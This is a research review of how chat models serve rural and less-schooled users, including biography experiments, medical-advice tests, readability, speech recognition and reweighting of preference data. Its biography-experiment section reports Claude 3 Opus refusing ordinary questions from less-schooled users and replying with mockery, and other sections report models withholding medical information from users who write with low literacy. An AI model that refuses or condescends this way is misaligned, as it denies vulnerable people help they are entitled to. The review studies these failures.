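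The accuracy test by Mire and colleagues also changed more than a low-literacy user would, because it put both answers into dialect as well as the prompt. Someone who misspells a question still gets answers in ordinary spelling. The 4-point drop combines any effect of the question with any effect of the answers, so it could be too high for such a user. It could also be too low for someone whose question is too short or garbled for the model to interpret. A closer test would take real messages from people who write with difficulty, pair each with two normally spelled answers, and ask the senders which one they prefer. Someone would have to read both answers aloud, since many of the senders would struggle to read them.

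## How do AI models behave towards rural and less-schooled users?

A reward model's mistakes matter to users only if they show up in the finished chat model. One way to check is to ask a chat model the same question on behalf of different people. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) ran the first detailed test of this kind in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placing a short biography of the user before each question.

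### The biography experiments

They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small open model Llama 3 8B answered these multiple-choice questions with and without a biography. In the main experiment, the user was one of four invented people:

- Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston
- Dr Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English
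- Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who had little schooling
- Alexei, from a small village in Russia, who had little schooling and writes imperfect English

On TruthfulQA, all three models gave Jimmy, Alexei and Dr Patel fewer correct answers than they gave a user with no biography. The drops on SciQ were smaller, and GPT-4's could have been due to chance.

Jimmy and Alexei have little schooling and come from small places, while the two scientists come from big cities, so the results can't show which trait mattered. None of the study's other experiments compared a villager with an otherwise identical city resident, but one varied schooling while keeping hobbies and other details the same. The table shows the share of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

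| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly schooled | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, little schooling | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, highly schooled | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, little schooling | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama 3 did much worse with any biography, even that of a highly schooled American, so the extra text itself seems to have lowered its scores. Only Claude showed a clear effect of schooling, with little schooling lowering its score by about 2 points for the American user and about 25 for the Iranian user.

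Claude's refusals follow the same pattern. It refused 10.9% of questions from less-schooled foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no user biography was given and 3.0% for less-schooled Americans. GPT-4 refused almost nothing. Claude withheld answers from less-schooled foreign users about nuclear power, drugs, anatomy and women's health that it gave to other users. In one refusal, it said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". In another, it declined to say when ovulation usually occurs because the question didn't fit the user's interest in fishing and old cars.

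Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less-schooled users, compared with under 1% for highly schooled ones. Some of the condescending replies they quote give the right answer in imitation broken English ("A bar graph, Alexei"). The refusal rate may therefore include replies that answered the question but ignored the required format.

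These results probably overstate what real users experienced. A language model wrote most of the biographies, which the researchers acknowledge are caricatures. People also rarely describe their background before asking a science question, although chatbots with a memory feature may now store similar details. All the questions were in English, and all three models are long out of date.

Two larger studies support this caution about biographies, although they covered traits such as race and gender, not schooling or rural residence. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of signalling who a user is, across seven models. Explicit statements such as "I am a woman" produced more bias than subtler clues such as earlier conversations. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau,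 Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) measured how each clue changed the advice of three models, including GPT-5.2. The changes were almost identical for Black and White users when the same kind of clue, such as a first name, signalled their race (a correlation of 0.98), but less similar when different kinds of clue signalled the same race (0.66). A biography test of less-schooled users may therefore measure how models react to biographies more than how they treat less-schooled people.

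### What has changed in newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun the biography test on models from 2025 or 2026. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their study at a conference in March 2026, but its results are for the 2024 models.

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon, is the closest thing to a newer test. It gave 15 models a psychological test about which emotion a person would feel in a given situation. Before each question, the model received a stored profile of an advantaged or a disadvantaged user, which was irrelevant to the question. Six models still did significantly better with the advantaged user, by 1 to 5 points, while one small model did significantly better with the disadvantaged user, by 7 points.

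For some models, adding a profile changed scores more than the choice of profile did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% without a profile, 80% with an advantaged one and 77% with a disadvantaged one. The disadvantaged profiles combined several obstacles, including those related to money, family background and connections, so they are only a rough proxy for little schooling.

Outright refusals have become rare, at least on medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) counted them for four commercial models in nine languages. GPT-4o, from 2024, refused 2.0% of questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, but none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The percentages imply about 400 questions per language, so GPT-4o's 2.0% is about eight refusals. The questions included no information about the user, so a newer model might still refuse more often if told that the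 user was a villager with little schooling.

### Typos, slang and simple questions

The way people write may reveal that they have little schooling. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how writing style affects medical advice. They used a language model to alter thousands of patient notes in nine ways without changing the clinical facts. Typos and extra spaces imitated patients with limited English or little experience of technology. Other changes added slang, dramatic expressions or signs of uncertainty.

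Four models, including GPT-4, then advised whether each patient should manage at home, visit a clinic or have a test. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that all nine changes made the models 7 to 9% more likely to suggest managing at home. Slang and dramatic language had the largest effect. In follow-up work, the researchers found that the same changes did not make human clinicians less accurate. Someone who lives hours from a clinic may also accept advice to stay at home more readily, and if the advice is wrong, it may take longer to correct.

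*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of newer models, found a milder problem. It used 60 low-risk health questions, each written in several ways in English and Chinese. Some versions used accurate medical terms and clear structure, while others expressed the same need in less technical, less organised language. The researchers call the second style a signal of low health literacy, although no low-literacy users wrote the questions. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other general-purpose models.

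The models answered every question, and medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But all five models left out more information when a question's wording suggested low health literacy. Those answers scored 0.12 points worse on average on a five-point scale of missing information, and they contained fewer concrete next steps. An informal tone alone did not affect how much information was missing.

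The difference between the worst of the five models, Llama 3.3 70B, and the best, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was nearly seven times as large as the effect of low-literacy wording. Xu and colleagues also told the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone and adapt only the language. With this instruction, Claude's average score for missing information improved by about 8% and DeepSeek's got slightly worse. These averages combine both styles of question, so they don't show whether the gap between the styles narrowed.

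Poorly written prompts can also make answers worse outside medicine. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used an AI model to translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at several levels of fluency. The fluency scores ran from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics, which includes spelling and punctuation. The researchers then had 34 open models answer 5,000 of these prompts.

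A one-point improvement in one aspect of a prompt went with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, while a tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of about 0.21 points. Content and mechanics mattered most. The effect of content may be partly unavoidable, because the weakest prompts were deliberately vague and no model can fully answer a question that leaves out necessary information. The effect of bad spelling is harder to excuse, because the meaning is usually still clear.

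When prompts were poorly organised and used simple vocabulary, the models' answers had similar weaknesses, though they did not copy users' spelling mistakes. This hurts someone who wants a polished letter to an employer. A farmer who wants advice might benefit from the simple vocabulary, but not from the poor organisation. The study's judge, another language model, counted both as lower quality.

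### How hard the answers are to read

Researchers often measure reading difficulty with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

"Apply a split dose of urea" has six words and nine syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59, or about 4.5. By this measure a ten-year-old could read it, even though it uses an unfamiliar term and leaves out the amount. A chat model's answers could therefore score well on reading level and still be useless to a low-literacy user.

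Models adjust their language to clues about the user. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied how three small open models answer work-related questions when users mention facts about themselves. The reading level of the answers changed when users said whether they had been to college or had a high or low income, but generally not when they mentioned race or gender. Simpler answers can help people who read with difficulty, as long as the information they need is still there.

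Models struggle to keep answers informative even when someone explicitly asks for a simpler one. *ELI-Why* (2025) asked GPT-4 for explanations suited to different levels of education. Readers at those levels found them 20% less informative than explanations that laypeople had put together. The study used each reader's highest qualification as a proxy for what they needed, so it did not test reading ability directly.

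*Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) asked newer models for answers at five levels of complexity. On one set of questions, GPT-5.1's answers got longer with every step up in complexity 98% of the time, but their jargon increased with every step only 5% of the time. Length, jargon and information all increased with every step in 3% of cases for GPT-5.1 and 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had the most trouble distinguishing the more advanced levels, so these low figures may reflect weak answers for experts more than weak answers for beginners. Still, they suggest that a user who asks for a simpler answer may mainly get a shorter one.

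### Speech and local languages

Voice input helps people who find typing hard, but only if the software recognises what they say. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) tested ten speech recognition systems on 10,934 recorded questions from FarmerChat, Digital Green's advice service. The speakers were farmers and the extension workers who advise them, recorded between June 2024 and February 2025. Not every system was tested in every language.

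The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Chandrashekar and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the transcripts from the best system in each language. "Unusable" means the transcript had a completely different meaning, and "poor" means errors in key terms would lead to different advice.

| Language | Word error rate | Rated unusable | Rated poor |
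|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 16.2% | 18.4% | 18.2% |
| Telugu | 33.2% | 11.9% | 15.1% |
| Odia | 35.1% | 21.9% | 28.3% |

By these ratings, about a third of Hindi questions and half of Odia questions would have led to the wrong advice. One error turned the Hindi word *gehun* (wheat) into *gaon* (village). The ratings are uncertain because nobody checked GPT-4o's judgments against human experts' judgments. Telugu's ratings were surprisingly good given its high word error rate, perhaps because Telugu questions tended to be shorter, which left less room for serious mistakes.

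Background conversation was the most common problem with the recordings, since farmers often ask for advice when other people are around. Google's Chirp 3 had a word error rate of 88% on the full Hindi recordings but 30% when the researchers kept only the main speaker's words. The study shows that a farmer can get a bad answer because the chat model never received the right question. It did not include city residents, so it can't show how much worse the systems are for rural speakers.

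The cheapest models can also be much worse in local languages. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models have the knowledge needed to teach young children to read. The strongest models scored above 90%. Among models that cost at most $0.10 per million tokens (roughly, pieces of words), the best scored 96.4% in English but 69.6% in Kiswahili. Schools and services for poor rural areas are more likely to use cheap models, so rural users may get worse answers even if the leading models do well in those users' language.

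### How much of this comes from preference data?

No study has isolated how much of this behaviour comes from missing rural or low-literacy raters. That would require training two models that differ only in whether their preference data include such raters, then testing both with rural and low-literacy users. At best, existing studies rule out preference data as the main cause of some problems and show that other explanations are plausible for the rest.

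Speech recognition errors are the easiest to separate from the effects of preference data, because they happen before the chat model reads anything. If a question about wheat is transcribed as a question about a village, better preference data could at most teach the model to ask what the user meant.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text, could explain poor performance in languages with little written material, and it might also explain some of the mocking replies. In one reply to a less-schooled user, Claude wrote that biology "wasn't exactly a priority subject for us country folk". The "us" suggests that the model was continuing the biography in the user's voice instead of answering as an assistant, though this is a guess based only on the wording.

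A third possible cause is that models infer too much from signs of little schooling. Fuentes and Mueller found a pattern of activity inside the models that differed between text by self-described experts and text by self-described novices. When they strengthened this pattern, the answers became more complex, and when they weakened it, the answers became simpler. This shows that a model's internal estimate of someone's expertise can change how it writes. It doesn't show whether models learn to link schooling with expertise in pretraining or in a later stage. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may leave out medical information for a similar reason, but they did not test this.

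Safety training could explain some of Claude's refusals, since many concerned weapons, drugs or sex. But a rule based only on dangerous topics would have affected everyone equally, and Claude refused less-schooled Americans no more often than users without a biography. The refusals seem to depend on both a sensitive topic and an assumption about the user. Safety training also overlaps with preference data, because developers such as Anthropic have trained models on which answers people judged less harmful. Refusals also can't explain GPT-4's wrong answers, since it hardly ever refused.

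Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that raters with little expertise reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs, so models learn to tell less-educated users what they want to hear. But most of the known raters had degrees, and standard reward models don't receive a description of the rater. It would be hard for a model to learn how less-schooled people reward answers if hardly any of them were in the data.

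### Before and after preference tuning

Comparing the same model at several stages of training gives better evidence about the cause. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) does this for chat models built on two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral. It examines supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, separately from the preference tuning that follows.

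To test the models on different kinds of English, they used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and another guesses it. The models had to guess the word from conversations between American, Indian or Nigerian players. Before any tuning, accuracy was only about 5 to 8%, and differed by about one point between the groups. After both stages of training, the gap reached as much as 17.1 points. Most of it appeared during supervised fine-tuning, as the results for two models built on Mistral show:

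| Gain from supervised fine-tuning, in points | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenChat | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

Preference tuning changed much less. It significantly improved one model's results for American English, which widened the gap slightly, and had no significant effect on the other model. For these two models, preference data was not the main source of the gap in this game.

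That conclusion doesn't extend far. In three of the four chat models, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human choices, but Meta did not release the version from before preference tuning, so Ryan and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The untuned models also played the game so badly that they could hardly have shown a large gap, so supervised fine-tuning may have revealed the models' existing weakness with Indian and Nigerian English. Country is also a poor proxy for rural residence or schooling.

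Ryan and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's biases reach the chat model. They used the Starling reward model to score countries as answers to questions such as which one has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched how favourably Americans rated the same countries in opinion polls, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.93. But the chat model trained with this reward model did not adopt that ranking, and instead ranked countries much as other models built on Mistral did. The researchers attribute this to the tuning prompts, which did not include questions like these, so the reward model could not affect the answers.

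This suggests that the lower scores some reward models give to dialect, for example, may have little effect on a chat model if the tuning prompts contain no dialect. But it also suggests that users missing from the data could be worse off even if preference tuning doesn't harm them. If nobody asks about goats or writes as a villager would, tuning may not correct what the model learned earlier.

Preference data can reduce a gap even if it did not cause it. Fang and colleagues used DPO to train two small models on 500 pairs of answers, favouring correct answers that ignored an irrelevant user profile. Before training, Gemma 2 2B was 5.5 points more accurate with advantaged users than with disadvantaged ones. Afterwards, it was 2.3 points more accurate with disadvantaged users. The gap for Qwen 3 1.7B shrank from 1.7 to 0.4 points. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions.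 An AI judge could pick the preferred answers without ratings from disadvantaged people because the questions had correct answers. Questions of personal preference, such as whether a farmer would rather have the dose in bottle caps, do not.

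## Can reweighting the existing data fix the gap?

The cheapest remedy is to keep the existing data and give some people's judgments more weight, as pollsters do when too few young people answer the phone. Because reweighting collects no new judgments, it depends on who already took part and which answers they saw.

### How the weights work

In a survey, each group's weight is

weight = share of the population / share of the sample

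Of PRISM's 1,500 participants, 43 (2.9%) had not completed secondary school. If a developer wants a reward model for a population in which, say, 40% of people left school that early, each of the 43 gets a weight of about 14 and each of the other 1,457 gets about 0.62. These weights multiply the penalties during training, so a surprising choice that used to add 1.31 to the total now adds about 18 if an early school leaver made it and about 0.8 if anyone else did. Some raters also make far more comparisons than others, so a developer who wants to weight by person rather than by comparison must divide each rater's weight by the number of comparisons they made.

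The weighted data have the right shares but contain less information than their size suggests. Survey researchers measure the loss with the effective sample size, in a formula usually credited to the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For PRISM, the effective sample size is 1,500² / (43 × 13.95² + 1,457 × 0.62²), or about 250. The weighted 1,500 people are about as informative as 250 people drawn in the right proportions.

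Nearly all of the loss comes from giving 43 early school leavers 40% of the total weight. Adding a million graduates would raise the effective sample size only to about 270, while adding another 43 early school leavers would raise it to about 475.

A smaller effective sample makes the scores noisier, and tuning amplifies the noise. With 250 people giving one judgment each, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 2.5 points for 1,500 equally weighted people. In the fertiliser example, the two answers are tied when the data has the right shares. With β = 0.1, a 6-point sampling error would turn those even odds into about 11 to 1 in favour of one answer.

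A developer can reduce the noise by capping the weights. A cap of 5 raises the effective sample size to about 760, but the 43 then supply only 19% of the total weight, less than half the share the developer wanted.

### People whom no weight can reach

If a group's share of the sample is zero, the formula divides by zero. Reweighting therefore requires every group to appear at least sometimes, which survey researchers call coverage. Gaps in coverage limited Kirk and colleagues when they tried to match PRISM's US and UK samples more closely to the census.

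The researchers compared the share of participants in each combination of age, gender and ethnicity with census figures, then tried to pick 300 participants per country in the right proportions. Some targets were fractions, such as 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24. Weighting can match a fractional target, but it can't represent a group with no participants, and the researchers had no Asian women aged 45 to 54. They also left out non-binary participants because the census tables had no matching category, and therefore no population share to aim for.

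Discarding people to match the population on a few recorded traits cut the UK sample from 283 eligible people to 243 and the US sample from 297 to 230. Even then, the UK sample had too few people over 65 and the US sample had too many white people. Kirk and colleagues warn that discarding people this way can make a sample less representative on traits nobody recorded.

Part of the problem arose during recruitment. When a place reserved for, say, someone over 65 takes too long to fill, Prolific gives it to someone from another group. Going back to the same people doesn't help either. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 participants, has much the same skew towards highly educated people as the original.

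The usual fix for an empty category is to merge it with a similar one, for example by giving more weight to Asian women aged 35 to 44. This assumes that the two groups would make similar choices. Weighting PRISM's 43 early school leavers up to 40% requires a similar assumption, because each of them then stands in for people who had no laptop, knew no English or could not have written the required feedback. Suppose the 43 read comfortably and choose the long fertiliser answer 50% of the time, while early school leavers in general choose it 20% of the time. Weighted support for the long answer would be 62%, when the true figure is 50%. Recruiting more people like the 43 would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

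Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, worked out exactly which reward models reweighting can produce. They assume that everyone's preferences are weighted sums of the same features and that the developer can choose a different weight for each person on each question. Reweighting can then produce a reward model only if, on every question, the model's score gap lies between the lowest and highest gaps among the people in the data. If individual raters' chances of choosing the long answer range from 60% to 85%, reweighting can produce any prediction in that range, but not the 20% that suits the goat's owner.

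If the developer doesn't know who made which choice, they have to weight everyone equally. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is then at most one possible result, apart from differences that don't show up on the training questions, however the developer weights those questions.

Coverage applies to answers as well as people. No weight can reveal a taste for bottle caps if no candidate answer used them.

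### A test of weighting on PRISM

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) reweighted PRISM's raters to resemble US adults on seven traits, including education but not rural residence. They used a lottery that organisers use to select citizens' assemblies. It draws only panels that meet a quota for each trait, and it makes the smallest chance of selection for any rater as large as possible, so that people with rare traits are not shut out. The largest panel that could meet the quotas included 145 of the 1,394 raters.

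The researchers trained three models with DPO, all starting from Llama 3.1 8B. The first learned only from the choices of a single panel drawn by the lottery. The second learned from every rater's choices, weighted by each rater's chance of being on a panel. The third used every rater's choices without weights.

To compare the models, the researchers used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle, then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the principles. The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, and the panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

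The difference between 52% and 62% is surprising, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective equals the panel objective averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. They drew only one panel, so the difference may be due to luck. It may also be due to repetition. Every model received the same number of training updates, so the panel's 5,737 pairs came up about 20 times each, while the full set's 57,750 pairs came up only twice. The researchers checked for this by training the panel model for fewer steps, and it still came first. But they matched the models on how far they had moved from their starting point, not on how often they had seen each pair.

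The experiment is the most direct test of demographic weighting on real preference data, and it found a small gain. It doesn't show whether people with little schooling benefited, because a language model judged the results against a set of principles from the American public as a whole. Only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from the United States. The quotas also applied to one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right number of early school leavers even if all of them were young men.

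### Weights that follow the worst-served group

Survey weights are meant to make each group's share of the data match its share of the population, but a reward model trained on correctly weighted data can still suit one group badly. Coyne makes the same point about representative rater pools, which may still produce a reward model that doesn't reflect the range of the raters' preferences. Several training methods therefore weight each group by how badly the model currently serves it.

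Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, look for the model whose largest group penalty is as small as possible:

minimise over models: the maximum over groups of (average DPO penalty for the group)

(The method's initials, GRPO, also stand for group relative policy optimization, an unrelated and better-known training method.) Every prompt in the training data carries a label for the rater's group, so the model can learn different answers for different groups. Training repeats five steps:

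1. Draw a judgment at random and note its group.
2. Calculate the penalty for that judgment under the current model.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × penalty × N/N_g), where N is the number of judgments, N_g is the number from this group and η is a small step size.
4. Rescale all the groups' weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Adjust the model to lower the penalty, in proportion to the group's weight times N/N_g.

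The factor N/N_g corrects for how rarely a group is drawn. A group with 5% of the judgments comes up in about one draw out of 20, so each of its judgments counts 20 times. After that correction, only the penalties change the weights. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have average penalties of 0.6 and 0.9. With η = 0.01, the second group would hold about 82% of the weight after 500 steps if its penalty didn't improve.

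In simulations with two artificial groups, this worked better for the worse-served group than ordinary training did. It also beat weighting by group size alone, which can't help when the groups are the same size but one group's preferences are harder to learn.

Ramesh and colleagues then tried a version of the method on Gemma 2B, a small open model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as preferred and another, chosen at random, as rejected. The method lowered the penalty for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. If the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries, the two worst-served were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so weighting by size would have made each Japanese judgment count least.

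Country is again only a proxy, and using a country's most popular reply leaves out everyone who disagreed with it. The finished model also needs the user's group in its prompt, so a chatbot would have to ask the goat's owner about her schooling or guess it.

A group's penalty can also be high because its members disagree with each other. Even a perfect model has a penalty of 0.69 per choice when a group is split evenly between two answers, compared with 0.33 when 90% of the group agree. People who struggle to read both answers may choose almost at random, and the method would keep adding weight to judgments that contain little information. To avoid this, a developer would have to compare each group's penalty with the lowest one achievable for that group.

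Concentrating on the worst case can lower average performance, and the method has a setting for balancing the two. When groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn, the method has no significant advantage over ordinary training.

### MaxMin and the smallest group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed alongside their impossibility result, learns a separate reward model for each group without needing group labels. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The training program assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts all of that rater's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats until the assignments settle. In a test with 60 raters simulated by GPT-4, the method had sorted every rater correctly after four rounds.

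The chat model then learns from all the reward models. At each step, the program finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the chat model to raise that score:

maximise over models: the minimum over groups of (average score from the group's reward model) − β × distance from the starting model

In the film-review experiment, MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive, as the larger group wanted, and short, as the smaller group wanted. It could satisfy both groups because their preferences were compatible. If one group wants long answers about fertiliser and the other wants short ones, no single answer can satisfy both.

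When the groups want different answers, the outcome depends on how the program compares their scores. Adding 100 to every score in one group's reward model would fit that group's choices equally well but change which group looks worst off. In the fertiliser example, ignoring the distance term, MaxMin writes the long answer half the time if each group's two scores average zero, and 62% of the time if each group's less-liked answer scores zero. We can't tell from the groups' choices which zero point is fairer.

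In the larger experiment on reading level, the MaxMin model beat the untuned model 60% of the time by the smaller group's standards. A model with a single reward did so 45% of the time when the other group had ten times as many raters, and 52% of the time when the groups had equal numbers. The 52% figure is the fairer comparison, because MaxMin's own reward models appear to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group. The test used only 50 prompts, so each of these percentages is uncertain by about 14 points.

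*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) tested what happens when the worst-off group also has the fewest judgments. The paper repeated the film-review experiment and varied the smaller group's share from 1% to 20%. The smaller the share, the worse MaxMin served the group, which reached rough parity only at a share of about 20%. This happens because each group's reward model learns only from that group's judgments, so MaxMin can prioritize a small group while relying on a poor estimate of what the group wants.

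Their alternative splits each reward model in two. A shared part learns from everyone which features of an answer matter to people, and a small group-specific part learns how much each feature matters to the group. If the shared part has learned to recognise clarity, completeness and brevity from everyone's choices, the choices of a few early school leavers only need to show how they balance the three. In the researchers' analysis, the upper bound on a group's error shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset, not the group's.

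The table shows how well the tuned models satisfied the smaller group. Models trained on the group's true preferences scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on maths.

| Smaller group's share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
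| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the smaller group made up a small part of the data, as early school leavers do in PRISM. On the maths problems, MaxMin did better once the smaller group reached 15%. However, MaxMin's maths scores were erratic, with a better result at 1% than at 5%, so another run might give rather different results.

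Formulas generated all the preferences in these experiments, and the groups overlapped by design. In the film-review task, the larger group wanted brevity and the smaller group wanted 30% brevity and 70% positivity. Sharing should help much less with a taste that only the smaller group has, such as an interest in bottle caps, because the shared part has to learn it from the same few judgments that MaxMin would have used.

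### Pushing scores together

Li and colleagues, who audited nine reward models on PRISM, also proposed a repair called Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It changes the scores directly and needs no new judgments from people. From the replies that GPT-4o had written in the role of each demographic group, they selected pairs to which the reward model gave clearly different scores. They then retrained the reward model to minimise

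(1 − λ) × (average squared difference between the paired scores) + λ × (squared change in the model's parameters)

The first term pulls the paired scores together and the second keeps the model close to its original state. With λ = 1, nothing changes. With λ = 0, the best solution gives every answer the same score, as Li and colleagues point out, and such a model is useless. They tried several values in between and reported the best results for two reward models:

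| | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after | Llama 3.2 3B, before | Llama 3.2 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average disparity in agreement | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Chat Hard | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

The disparity, averaged here over nine traits, fell from about 6 points to about 3. The other rows show how often the reward model picks the better answer in standard tests. These scores all fell, and the Llama model lost 11 points on Chat Hard, which contains trickier conversations.

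The disparity between groups can shrink even when the worst-served group ends up worse off. If two groups' agreement rates fall from 66% and 60% to 62% and 59%, the disparity halves. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for groups the models had served badly and sometimes fell slightly for the others, but their summary table doesn't break these changes down by education.

Equal scores also imply a 50–50 split in preferences, which is often wrong. The goat's owner and people like her prefer the bottle-cap answer 80% of the time, so that prediction would be off by 30 percentage points for them. Equal scores don't change the chat model's earlier habits either.

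FaRM makes more sense where the aim is neutrality. For example, a developer may not want the reward model to favour either a Hindu or a Muslim view of a controversial question when both are equally well argued. Neutrality about the length of an answer on fertiliser helps nobody, because each group has a preference that the reward model could learn. FaRM can't learn the missing group's preference, since none of its training pairs records a choice by anyone in that group.

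### When reweighting works

The methods differ in what the developer has to know.

| Method | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Survey weights | Each rater's group and the group's share of the population |
| Group robust preference optimization | The group behind each judgment, and later the group of each user |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which judgments came from the same rater, and how many groups to look for |
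| SharedRep-RLHF | Each rater's group |
| FaRM | Which group each written answer is supposed to represent |

MaxMin is the only one of these methods that could use preferences from rural raters whom the data doesn't identify as rural. But it groups people by how they choose, so it might separate those who like lists from those who don't, with rural raters in both groups.

Whichever method a developer uses, several conditions have to hold:

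- **Enough people:** If a group makes up a share P of the population, an effective sample size of n requires at least P² × n people from the group. For P = 40% and n = 1,000, that is 160 people, nearly four times as many as PRISM has.
- **The right people:** Those who took part must choose roughly as the absent members of their group would. More weight can't correct a difference between them.
- **The right answers:** The candidate answers must vary in whatever the group cares about.
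- **A way to use the result:** When groups want opposite things, even perfect weights produce only a compromise, unless the model can tell who is asking.

Community Alignment comes closer to meeting the first condition than PRISM does. About 470 of its 3,603 raters had no education beyond secondary school. Raising their share from 13% to 40% would take a weight of only about 3, and the effective sample size would still be about 2,200. Reweighting could therefore give people with that level of education a fair share of the influence while adding only modest noise. It could not do the same for low-literacy users, because every rater in that group had to know some English and explain their choices in writing.

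## Does collecting judgments from the missing people fix the gap?

Targeted elicitation means collecting new judgments from a group because it is missing from the data. It can record preferences that reweighting can't recover. It is feasible, since projects in India have hired thousands of villagers for AI work. But most projects that collected judgments used them only to test finished models, and the only one with published figures on schooling had mostly hired people with higher education. No project is known to have trained a reward model on judgments from rural or low-literacy people and then shown that the model served them better.

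### Who took part

Much of this work in India goes through Karya, an organisation that pays people in low-income communities to do small digital tasks on their phones. By January 2026, 134,565 workers in 28 states had joined, according to Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025), and 58% of its workforce were women. Its partners in 2025 included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so large AI companies already have a supplier that can reach people the usual labeling platforms miss.

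In *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), Karya workers compared chat models in ten Indian languages. Karya, Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in AI, then created Samiksha, which tests models on questions that ordinary people write. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, and *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) describes the full study. In farming, the AIEP initiative made its own set of test questions. Collis and colleagues reported the initiative's survey of farmers in Kenya and Bihar.

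| Project | People | What they did | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pariksha | Native speakers of ten Indian languages | Made about 90,000 judgments of 30 models | Ranked finished models |
| Samiksha pilot | 15 question writers aged 19 to 36, and 23 raters (12 people did both) | Wrote health questions and judged answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam | Tested three finished models |
| Samiksha, full study | Native speakers of 11 languages | Made about 150,000 judgments of 17 models | Ranked finished models and adjusted AI judges |
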